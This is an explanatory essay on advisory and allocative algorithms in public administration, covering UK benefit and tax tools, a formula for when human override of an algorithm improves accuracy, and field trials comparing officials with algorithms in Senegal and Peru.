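# Advisory and Allocative Algorithms in Public Administration, and Human Override

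## What it means for an algorithm to advise or to allocate

Public bodies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, and which restaurant an inspector visits next. Many of them now use an algorithm for some of this work. An algorithm is a series of steps that turns information into a result, and it need not involve artificial intelligence. A benefit formula in a statute is an algorithm, and so is a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict something about new ones.

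In public administration, advisory and allocative algorithms differ mainly in what happens to their output. An advisory algorithm produces a recommendation, score or draft that an official may accept or reject, whereas an allocative algorithm's output takes effect as the decision unless someone later reverses it. The official is the public employee (caseworker, inspector, judge, assessor) who receives the output or would otherwise decide.

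### From score to decision

A score is a number that a system attaches to a case, usually an estimate of how likely something is. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Claimants can ask for an advance to cover costs before their first payment arrives. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's official description of the tool, calls it a supervised machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment. "Supervised" means that the model learned from past cases with known outcomes.

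A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into an action. With a threshold of 0.8, a claim that scores 0.83 goes to a caseworker and a claim that scores 0.79 does not. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, because a lower one catches more incorrect claims but also flags more people whose claims are correct. Staffing often determines the threshold. An office that can review 500 cases a week can rank its cases and take the top 500, so hiring more reviewers would lower the cut-off.

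A recommendation attaches a proposed action to a case, such as "review before paying". A decision changes someone's position, for example by paying or refusing a claim. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) described the process at the time. The model scored new claims, staff reviewed the high-scoring ones while the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) held back payment, and staff then either paid the claim or investigated further. DWP has told a parliamentary committee that, over three years, its advances model flagged about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then reviewed and rejected.

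### The range of designs

Designs differ in how much has to happen before an output takes effect. At one end, an official sees a score and can use or ignore it. The tool in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* predicts from the words in a claimant's message whether the person may be at risk of harm, and staff use the prediction to decide which messages to answer first.

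An algorithm comes closer to allocating when its output stands unless someone changes it. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began matching Child Benefit records against travel data on a large scale to find claimants who seemed to have left the country. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. Whatever checks staff made beforehand, these claimants had to prove they were eligible before they could get the money back.

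A third design approves automatically and sends possible refusals to a person. DWP's fraud checks came close to this, since only high scores triggered a human review, according to The Guardian. The same algorithm is therefore allocative when it approves and advisory when it flags a possible refusal. This asymmetry makes sense where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, but it lets errors in the applicant's favour through without human review.

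At the allocative end of the range, a formula alone determines the outcome. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that legislation sets the eligibility rules for each UK benefit and the method for calculating the amount. For a Universal Credit claimant in work, the monthly award is calculated from the earnings that employers report to HMRC. No official considers the case each month, though the claimant can ask for a correction afterwards.

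### Allocating money and allocating attention

An algorithm can allocate a benefit itself, or it can allocate official attention, such as reviews, audits, visits and phone calls. Sometimes the attention is meant to help. A Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* gives the department's estimate that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. More often, the attention is scrutiny. Under powers that DWP first used in 2026, banks flag accounts that may break certain eligibility rules. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes the flag as a prompt for further enquiries, not a sign of wrongdoing in itself.

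DWP's trial of a model for Targeted Case Reviews shows that the two kinds of allocation can be separate, since a model can help select cases without deciding them. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a Universal Credit claimant is getting the right amount, and can uncover an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. The programme began in 2022. By March 2025 it had about 6,000 staff and had covered 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing machine learning to help choose which claims to review. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* quotes the department's statement that decisions on selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff".

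The model is not even advisory on entitlement, since it produces no recommendation about what the claimant should receive. It is closer to allocative in how it directs officials' attention. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that the model would help officials prioritise cases, which could mean that an official edits the list or that it goes straight to the reviewers. In the second arrangement, the model's output determines who faces a review. The claimant would have little chance to contest that, because DWP keeps some of the selection criteria confidential.

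Being selected for review burdens claimants even when the official then decides correctly. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, which reports the concerns of the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, says that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, some of it years old, or risk losing the benefit. DWP no longer routinely suspends claims that its fraud-detection system flags, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K welcomed the change but told Big Issue that suspensions by the review team can still last for months, whether a person or a program prompted them. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review, and afterwards had serious doubts about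 whether the process can stay fair at this scale.

Press coverage of the trial repeats the figure that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. International Business Times UK credits it to the Administrative Fairness Lab, whose project report, *Millions Reviewed*, came out in September 2026 and is available through the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives a similar official figure for 2024-25, when 20 per cent of reviewed claims were incorrect, a lower share than DWP had expected. If the lab is also right that DWP reviews more than a million awards a year, about 790,000 of those reviews find no error.

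The figure describes the review programme, not the model on trial. By itself, it also doesn't show whether targeting works, because that depends on how many errors a random sample would have found. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly told DWP officials that reviews were finding errors in 30 per cent of claims, the same as random sampling, and asked why they should pay for targeting. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* records their answer, that the system could reach a higher hit rate in time. DWP has since compared its separate advances model with a random control group and found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. A hit rate also covers only reviewed claims, so it leaves out incorrect claims that the model misses.

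### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the outcome. If an official can reject any of an algorithm's recommendations but never does, those recommendations determine the outcomes, even though the official still has formal authority.

DWP's handling of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether an algorithm advises or allocates. A tool compares the condition that a claimant enters with a central list and picks the closest match. According to The Independent, DWP reports that the match is correct 87 per cent of the time, and a human agent then reviews the case and decides the award. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions on who is* adds that the system has processed more than 780,000 cases since July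 2020 and that, by the department's account, agents do not simply accept its result. If the 87 per cent held throughout, about 100,000 of those cases carried a wrong match. To judge how much authority agents have, an outsider would need to know what they did with those cases, not just what they are supposed to do. Even a record of how often agents departed from the match would need careful interpretation, since an agent who never departs from it may agree on the merits or may have stopped reading the cases.

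An official can also hold real authority when software produces the final result. Suppose a caseworker judges whether two people live together as a couple and enters the answer in a form, and software then calculates the award. The caseworker's judgement has determined the result, even though the calculation came last. DWP estimates that mistakes and delays by officials led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025-26, in a system where the law prescribes how to calculate each sum. Employers also have some of this power, through the earnings figures they report. The Spectator reports that HMRC has never built automated checks on the figures it receives, and that advisers describe repeatedly asking for manual reviews of awards calculated from wrong ones. Courts use their own tests for who made a decision, and the results need not match who held real authority.

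### Four ways a case can end

An override is an official's decision that departs from the algorithm's output. Once officials can override, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Official follows the output | Official overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Right decision | False override if the new decision is wrong |
| **Output is wrong** | The error stands | Correction if the new decision is right |

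Two rates summarise the table. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that officials correct. The false override rate, *d*, is the share of right outputs that officials replace with a wrong decision. Whether override improves decisions depends on both rates and on how often the algorithm errs. The "if" in the bottom right cell matters when a decision has more than two possible answers. For example, an official who changes a wrong award of £400 to a wrong award of £450 has overridden the output without correcting it.

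A case in the lower left cell counts as over-reliance, or automation bias, only if the official followed a wrong output when other available evidence showed that it was wrong. If the file held no such evidence, the decision is still an error, but the official did not over-rely. The opposite fault is disregard, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct output.

Sorting cases into these cells requires ground truth, an independent measure of what the right decision was. The 7,000 advance requests that DWP staff rejected all belong in the left-hand column, because the official acted on the flag. But that count does not separate good flags from bad ones, and it leaves out the flags that staff dismissed. In the process The Guardian described, the results of reviews also went back into the model. Without an outside check, a wrongful rejection would be fed back as apparent evidence that the flag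 was right.

### Who can manipulate the inputs

A manipulated input is data or a document that an applicant, official or third party falsifies or arranges in order to change the output. DWP estimates that fraud by claimants cost £6.8 billion in 2025-26, against £2.0 billion for honest mistakes by claimants. It separates the two by whether it suspects intent, and its definition of fraud includes keeping quiet about a change of circumstances, so an omission can also be a manipulation. The National Audit Office mentions attacks by organised crime as well as fraud by individuals. An employer can misstate wages, a landlord can inflate a rent, and an official can enter a false fact to get a favoured applicant through. DWP's published categories of overpayment do not list false entries by officials separately.

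People can arrange an algorithm's inputs without lying. For example, a person who learns that a formula counts savings might move money to a relative before applying. DWP says it keeps some of its review criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. An agency can keep a risk model's criteria confidential, but it can hardly do the same with an entitlement formula that Parliament has enacted.

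### The case for each design

The argument for letting an algorithm's output stand starts with the failings of human decision-makers. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, list fatigue, memory lapses, confirmation bias, racial and gender bias, and a working memory that can hold only a handful of variables at once. A formula treats identical files identically. It is also fast, which matters because delay causes harm. Coglianese and Lai cite a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the US Internal Revenue Service in early 2022. A formula also doesn't favour relatives or political friends, unless the people who wrote it or who supply its data have built that favouritism in. They argue that algorithms should be compared with existing human procedures, including their faults, rather than with perfection. For them, the agency must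 be able to state the goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and test whether the system improves on what it replaces. Consistency is worth less when the rule is wrong, and the Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK.

There are three arguments for leaving the decision with an official. Caseworkers often have soft information about a case or a colleague that never reaches the algorithm. They can also give a claimant reasons and listen to the reply. Most importantly, they can review a case before the output takes effect, when an error is still easy to fix. HMRC's experience with Child Benefit supports checking early. Its pilot included an early check of payroll records, but HMRC dropped the check for the first full rollout, and far more eligible claimants lost their payments.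 HMRC then restored the check, reinstated some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month to prove eligibility before any suspension. Only some of these safeguards involve human judgement, however. A payroll check is a data match, and a month's notice protects people whether an official or an algorithm decides. An official adds protection only if the rate at which they catch wrong outputs exceeds the rate at which they spoil right ones, by a margin that depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

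## Working out whether human override improves decisions

The size of that margin follows from the four cells. Take decisions with only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a claim, and let *a* be the probability that the algorithm is right. A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the algorithm was right and the official left its output alone, or the algorithm was wrong and the official corrected it. With *c* as the correction rate and *d* as the false override rate,

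final accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without override, accuracy is simply *a*. Override therefore changes it by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*, which is the share of cases that officials put right minus the share that they spoil. The change is positive only when

*c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the algorithm is right. An algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, so for override to improve decisions, officials must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

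Suppose this algorithm processes 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Officials with *c* = 0.40 correct 40 of those. If *d* = 0.05, they also spoil 45 of the 900 right outputs, and accuracy falls to 0.895. If *d* = 0.03, they spoil 27, and accuracy rises to 0.913. Accuracy stays at 0.90 when *d* is about 0.044. Now suppose the algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time. Officials with *c* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.05 correct 120 errors and spoil 35 right outputs, which raises accuracy to 0.785.

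### Why a better algorithm is harder to improve

As an algorithm improves, officials have fewer errors to correct and more right outputs that they could wrongly change. They improve accuracy only if the share of errors they correct (*c*) is more than 2.3 times the share of right outputs they spoil (*d*) when the algorithm's accuracy (*a*) is 0.70, 19 times when it is 0.95 and 99 times when it is 0.99. At 0.99, officials who correct 40 per cent of errors must therefore spoil fewer than about 0.4 per cent of right outputs. Few people override this selectively. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people shown predictions from a model that was 90 per cent accurate were only 76 per cent accurate themselves, so they must have spoiled at least 15 per cent of its right predictions.

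Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition and apply their framework to seven medical studies. Clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In five of the studies the AI was simulated. The published counts give these rates:

| Task | *a* | *c* | *d* | *c*/*d* | Ratio needed | Final accuracy |
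|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
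| Spinal X-rays | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0.88 |

Override lowered accuracy in the first four studies and raised it in the last three. The colorectal study, in which 21 endoscopists used a working AI tool on 504 video clips, comes close to the 70 per cent example above.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest that false overrides were at least as much of a problem. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, more than the endoscopists did in the colorectal study. But they also rejected a fifth of its right answers, usually to keep their own wrong diagnosis.

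The break-even condition compares override with the algorithm alone. An agency that must leave the decision with an official needs to compare the official's decisions with and without advice instead. Advice improved officials' decisions in all seven studies, including the four where override did harm. Clinicians reading heart traces were 59 per cent accurate unaided and 66 per cent accurate with advice, although the AI alone was 70 per cent accurate.

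### What an override rate leaves out

With *a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.05, officials override 85 outputs in every 1,000. Accuracy would be 0.985 if all 85 overrides corrected errors, and 0.815 if they all replaced right outputs with wrong ones. The override rate is 8.5 per cent in each case, so it does not show whether overrides improve accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance as the probability of following a recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad separately.

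Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not significantly predict which group the judge fell into.

An agency that reserves overrides for the clearest cases may not improve them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested a version of this policy with AI helpers in place of officials. Requiring more agreement before an override made overrides rarer but did not consistently raise the share that corrected a wrong answer. Among the more accurate helpers, that share fell from 84 to 54 per cent when overrides had to be unanimous. Those overrides involved only five distinct questions, so the drop may be noise.

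### When one kind of mistake costs more

So far every error has counted the same. But a wrongful refusal can leave someone without rent money, while a wrongful grant costs the agency a payment it may recover. An agency can weigh the two differently only if it knows which errors are wrongful refusals and which are wrongful grants.

In the earlier case where override lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.895, suppose that the algorithm's 100 errors were split evenly between wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. Of the officials' 40 corrections, 30 reverse wrongful refusals and 10 stop wrongful grants. Of their 45 false overrides, 15 refuse eligible people and 30 pay ineligible ones.

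| | Algorithm alone | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 35 |
| Wrongful grants | 50 | 70 |
| Total errors | 100 | 105 |
| Cost if a refusal counts three times | 200 | 175 |
| Cost if a grant counts three times | 200 | 245 |

Here override removes 15 wrongful refusals and adds 20 wrongful grants, so it produces more errors but less harm if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant. The agency can also calculate the break-even weight. Override reduces harm overall if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.33 times as bad as a wrongful grant. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 1.33.

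Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, apply the same approach to bail. They give a weight of 1 to releasing someone without cash bail who then misses court or commits a crime, and vary the weight on demanding cash from someone who would have done neither. They then ask at which weights the judge's decisions are better than the algorithm's, and at which they are worse. The weight matters because most overrides were towards leniency. In the trial, judges who saw the algorithm's advice departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, and were more lenient than it advised in 162 of those.

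### More than two possible answers

When a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one produces the right one. But a caseworker who assigns jobseekers to one of six training programmes can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong programme. The correction rate in this case is the share of wrong recommendations that the caseworker rejects, multiplied by the share of those rejections that lead to the right choice.

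In another example, an algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, and a caseworker replaces 3 per cent of its right outputs with wrong ones. The caseworker also rejects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs, compared with the 40 per cent that officials caught in the first example. If half of the replacements for these wrong outputs are right, *c* is 0.30 and accuracy rises slightly, to 0.903. If only a third are right, *c* is 0.20 and accuracy falls to 0.893. A caseworker who can see that an output is wrong, but not what should replace it, may do better to ask for more evidence than to guess.

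When a decision sets a sum of money, counting right and wrong answers ignores the size of the error. If a claimant is due £460 and an official changes the award from £400 to £450, both awards count as wrong, even though the change cuts the shortfall from £60 to £10. An agency would do better to compare the average size of the error before and after override.

### A fixed number of places

An override in one person's favour takes a place from someone else when the number of places is fixed. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model a programme that serves ranked groups in order until its budget runs out. Members of the last group to receive anything, the cutoff group, have equal chances of getting what remains. Adding one person to a higher group lowers each of those chances by 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the cutoff group. Suppose that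 20 people have equal chances at the last 10 housing places. If an official moves someone from the bottom of the list to the top, nine places remain and each of the 20 people's chances drops from 50 to 45 per cent, a combined loss of one place.

The gain from such an override is the difference between how much the place helps the person who gets it and how much it would have helped the person who loses it. Moving up a family in real need achieves nothing on balance if it displaces a family in equal need. An official is likely to misjudge the difference because they have met one family and not the other.

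Hiring data offer a rare chance to see how candidates passed over in an override perform when they are hired later. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Carrier Management (2015), reporting their early results, described cases in which recruiters chose a candidate rated "yellow" over available, higher-rated "greens", and the firm later hired those greens for other openings. The greens stayed about 8 per cent longer in their jobs than the yellows chosen ahead of them. But length of stay is only part of what makes a good hire, and the recruiters might have been choosing more productive people.

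Fixing the number also makes the test of judgement fairer when there is no quota. A judge may override an algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which reflects her priorities more than her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' choices than under the algorithm's.

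### What officials need to know

Officials who override at random change right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *c* equals *d*. If they reverse a random tenth of the outputs of an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy falls to 82 per cent. To do better than chance, officials need something that helps them tell the algorithm's wrong outputs from its right ones.

Officials could improve on an algorithm using the same data, since many public algorithms are simple points systems that leave some patterns unused. The bail judges did not. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the decisions of the better and worse judges, using only the data available to both judge and algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, both slightly below the original algorithm. The real judges differed a great deal, with the better group outperforming its imitation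 and the worse group falling short of its own. This suggests that soft information helped the better judges and misled the worse ones.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. In court records, the worse judges detained more people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor. They also became harsher after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. These explanations are more tentative than the finding that the two groups differ.

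Officials may also catch errors that don't show in the file if they have independent access to the evidence, for example by telephoning an employer, inspecting a flat or questioning an applicant. An official who sees only the score and the documents behind it will tend to make the same mistakes as the algorithm, since both can be fooled by, for example, a forged payslip. In the spinal X-ray study, doctors made their own diagnoses from the images before seeing the AI's answer and went on to correct 86 per cent of its errors, though the study involved only seven doctors and 12 images.

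### When the person who knows more has other aims

Soft information is a reason to leave decisions with officials only if they use it for the agency's purposes. Economists treat this as a problem of delegation. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who introduced the distinction between formal and real authority, argued in 1997 that a superior who knows little will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Giving the subordinate the formal right to decide reduces the superior's control, but it also gives the subordinate more reason to gather information, because nobody can overrule the result. If an agency rarely lets officials override, they may therefore stop looking for errors, which lowers *c*.

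Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 why it can work badly for an agency to keep the decision and simply ask the official for information. A subordinate with different aims has a reason to distort the answer, so some of the information is lost. In his model, the superior does better to delegate unless their aims differ too much relative to the superior's uncertainty. A good algorithm reduces that uncertainty, so the agency should tolerate less bias from the official in exchange for local knowledge.

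An official in a small town might judge every stranger's claim correctly but grant every friend's claim, even though half of the friends are ineligible. The official's error rate would then be half the share of claims that come from friends. The official would make fewer errors than an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time as long as friends brought fewer than 20 per cent of claims. If the algorithm improved to 95 per cent, that limit would fall to 10 per cent. But it is generous to assume that the official makes no errors with strangers. An official who got 7 per cent of strangers' claims wrong would make more errors than the original algorithm once friends brought more than about 7 per cent of claims.

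When the number of places is fixed, favouritism does more harm, because every ineligible friend who gets a place shuts out an eligible stranger. The all-knowing official's limit then drops from 20 to 10 per cent. Barring officials from deciding friends' cases would remove this bias but also discard some of the soft information, since officials often know most about the people they are close to.

Records of real decisions make it hard to tell whether people override an algorithm because they have better information or because they have different aims. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cites evidence that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice on sentences. A judge might have a lawful reason to consider someone's job, but hardly their race. Hoffman and colleagues looked at results instead, and found that managers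 who appeared to hire against a test's recommendations made worse hires on average. One would expect the opposite if superior knowledge explained most of their overrides.

An agency might cap the number of overrides to limit how far officials can pursue their own aims. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, tested this idea on a standard housing dataset, using a model that balanced accuracy against two fairness goals. An overseer who changed just 1 per cent of decisions could reproduce the results of a wide range of other priorities. They take this as a sign that even a tightly limited overseer holds considerable power. But it also means that those priorities led to nearly the same decisions, so a cap still protects most applicants from an official's preferences, though not the few whose cases the official chooses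 to change.

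## Field trials that set algorithms against officials

An agency can do these calculations only if it knows how well its officials and its algorithm each perform. Researchers have compared the two in three trials inside working agencies, two in Senegal and one in Peru. In each trial, an algorithm made some decisions and officials made the rest. Tax inspectors chose more productive audits than a risk score did, a formula valued property far more accurately than field staff did, and managers in Peru probably distributed legal cases a little better than an automated system did.

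### Choosing firms for tax audits in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority traditionally gave inspectors much of the choice over which firms to audit. Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, explained that inspectors with a free choice can use soft information about firms but may misjudge cases, show bias or take bribes.

In the trial, inspectors picked half of the annual audit programme, and the other half was selected using a risk score. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the score as based on inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' tax declarations and in third-party data. For example, a firm would look suspicious if it declared less revenue than its customers reported paying it.

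The newest results are in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits the score had selected. Those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

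Earlier versions give very different figures for evasion. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that both sets of audits detected similar amounts, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff time. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89 per cent less evasion and that inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The World Bank's entry for the working paper by Bachas and colleagues now gives the newer figures of 47 per cent and 17 points.

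None of these abstracts explains the change. The new figures appeared around the time that the World Bank was checking whether the study's code produced its published results. In a review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every table and figure in the main text of a third submission. The researchers may have corrected something, but the review records no correction. Since the gap in completed audits barely moved, they probably changed how they measured or averaged evasion. One large firm can shift such an average because it can owe more than dozens of small ones. The gap in completed audits is therefore a firmer finding than the 47 per cent.

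That gap shows how officials can override an algorithm without formally rejecting its output. The score selected half of the programme, but inspectors had to carry out the audits, and they left more of the score's selections undone. Brockmeyer's abstract adds that the firms' observable characteristics cannot explain this. General hostility to algorithms isn't an obvious explanation either. *Discretion versus Algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), which reports the property tax trial, cites the audit researchers' finding that 80 per cent of inspectors favour data-driven selection. Inspectors may have known that some of the selected firms had little to collect, or they may have preferred their own cases.

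Undone audits could account for part of the missing revenue. If inspectors completed 60 per cent of the audits they chose and 43 per cent of those selected by the score, and a completed audit detected the same amount either way, audits from the score's list would detect 28 per cent less evasion. Researchers can see evasion only at audited firms, so nobody knows what the undone audits would have found.

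Brockmeyer and colleagues see the results as consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The tax authority also did not know in advance which firms were evading tax, as Knebelmann and colleagues point out, so it scored firms with a formula based on international practice rather than one fitted to known evasion.

The inspectors may also have had a different goal from the one the score was designed for. In the 2022 version, the firms that inspectors chose were larger than those chosen using the score, although evasion rates were similar in both groups. A larger firm that hides the same share of its income owes more money. Ranking firms by how suspicious they look may therefore recover less than looking for the largest sums.

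### Valuing property in Dakar

The property trial took place in the Dakar region, mostly between 2021 and 2023, during Senegal's first digital property tax census. The tax depends on what a property would earn in rent each year, but most rental agreements in the city are informal and the administration has no systematic record of prices. Knebelmann and colleagues randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing over 41,600 properties, into two groups of 47.

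In the first group, officials valued each property themselves. They asked owners or tenants about the rent, and used their own judgement when nobody could answer or the answer seemed unrealistic. These officials were temporary employees with four days of training.

In the second group, officials recorded 18 traits visible from outside, such as the type of fence, the quality of the doors and windows, and whether the building had a balcony. A formula combined these traits with the property's location and its built area, which the researchers took mainly from satellite images. The tablet did not show officials the resulting value, so they could not override it.

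The researchers hired licensed assessors, whose daily fee is ten times what the government pays field officials, to provide ground-truth valuations. The assessors valued 4,916 properties across the study area, and the researchers fitted the formula to these valuations. The main comparison uses 2,289 properties in the trial neighbourhoods. Officials' valuations differed from the assessors' by about 8.5 million CFA francs on average, and the formula's differed by 4.7 million, 45 per cent less.

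The researchers then applied a second, simpler formula to the same 47 neighbourhoods. It used location, built area and the number of floors, but no data entered by officials. Its average error was 3.7 million francs, 56 per cent below the officials'. Since both formulas valued the same properties, the difference in their errors comes from the formulas and their inputs. A further 97 neighbourhoods, where no census took place, served as a control group.

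Most of the results for tax rates also favour the formulas:

| | Officials | Formula with officials' entries | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (million francs) | 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average deviation from the median tax rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

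Some of the officials' inconsistency came from properties where they left the value blank. Without the blanks, the average deviation falls from 143 to 92 per cent of the median rate, which is still well above either formula's.

The second formula was allocative in practice, because the administration printed its values on the tax bills in these neighbourhoods. Across both groups, owners visited the tax office, complained or appealed over only about 4 per cent of properties, so an error on a bill was likely to go uncorrected.

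Knebelmann and colleagues describe the second formula as using only remote data, but they took the floor counts from the assessors' visits. The administration has satellite images that could supply building heights but has not processed them. The researchers report that their main results hold without floor counts. However, their chart of tax rates shows that without floor counts, the formula favoured expensive property even more than the officials' valuations did.

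Bribery does not seem to explain why officials undervalued expensive property. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive house, officials valued it on average at 31 per cent of its true value, although they had nothing to gain from a low answer. In the census, officials' median valuation of the most expensive fifth of properties was 23 per cent of the assessors' figure, and the pattern was similar whether or not the officials had met the owner. Many officials had little experience of this part of the market. Those who rented their own homes paid an average rent in the bottom 5 per cent of market values.

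Officials were biased as well as uninformed. They valued the same house 31 per cent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired rather than employed. Differences between officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in errors when officials set the values, and 9 per cent when they only recorded traits for the formula.

### How officials' entries undid the benefit of extra data

During development, when assessors recorded the traits, the detailed formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in property values, against 86 per cent for the simpler formula. In the census, however, officials recorded the traits and made many mistakes. Their entries increased the detailed formula's average error by 1.9 million francs compared with the assessors' entries for the same properties.

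Subtracting that amount gives the detailed formula an average error of roughly 2.7 million francs with the assessors' entries. Its error with officials' entries was 4.7 million, and the simpler formula's error was 3.7 million. The extra traits therefore reduced the error by about 1 million francs when assessors recorded them and increased it by about 1 million when officials did. The 2.7 million figure may be somewhat too low, because assessors supplied both the traits and the values that count as correct.

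The type of exterior cladding contributed most to the difference. Officials had to choose among six categories that take technical knowledge to tell apart. These errors are easy to explain as honest mistakes, though someone could also enter a false trait on purpose.

An agency can check for this problem before launch by having experts record the same traits again for a random sample of cases, then running the algorithm on both sets of entries. If a trait helps only when experts record it, the agency can simplify its categories, train officials to recognise them or leave the trait out. A test that uses only the experts' entries will overstate how well the algorithm performs in use.

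### Why officials kept an advantage on the cheapest homes

Officials were less likely than the formulas to overvalue cheap property. For the cheapest fifth of properties, their median valuation was 83 per cent of the assessors' figure, while both formulas' valuations were more than 20 per cent too high. This advantage is narrow, because officials' errors on cheap property were larger on average than the formulas'. But a bill that is too high may hurt a poor household more than one that is too low hurts the administration.

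A formula overvalues cheap homes partly because it lacks some of the features that make them cheap. The simpler formula gives two houses of the same size in the same neighbourhood the same value, even if one has a leaking roof. The World Bank's summary of the trial also attributes the problem to features missing from the data. An official who meets the owner may learn the actual rent or see inside. When officials had met the owner or the property was rented, they came closer to the detailed formula's accuracy on cheap property but remained far behind on expensive property.

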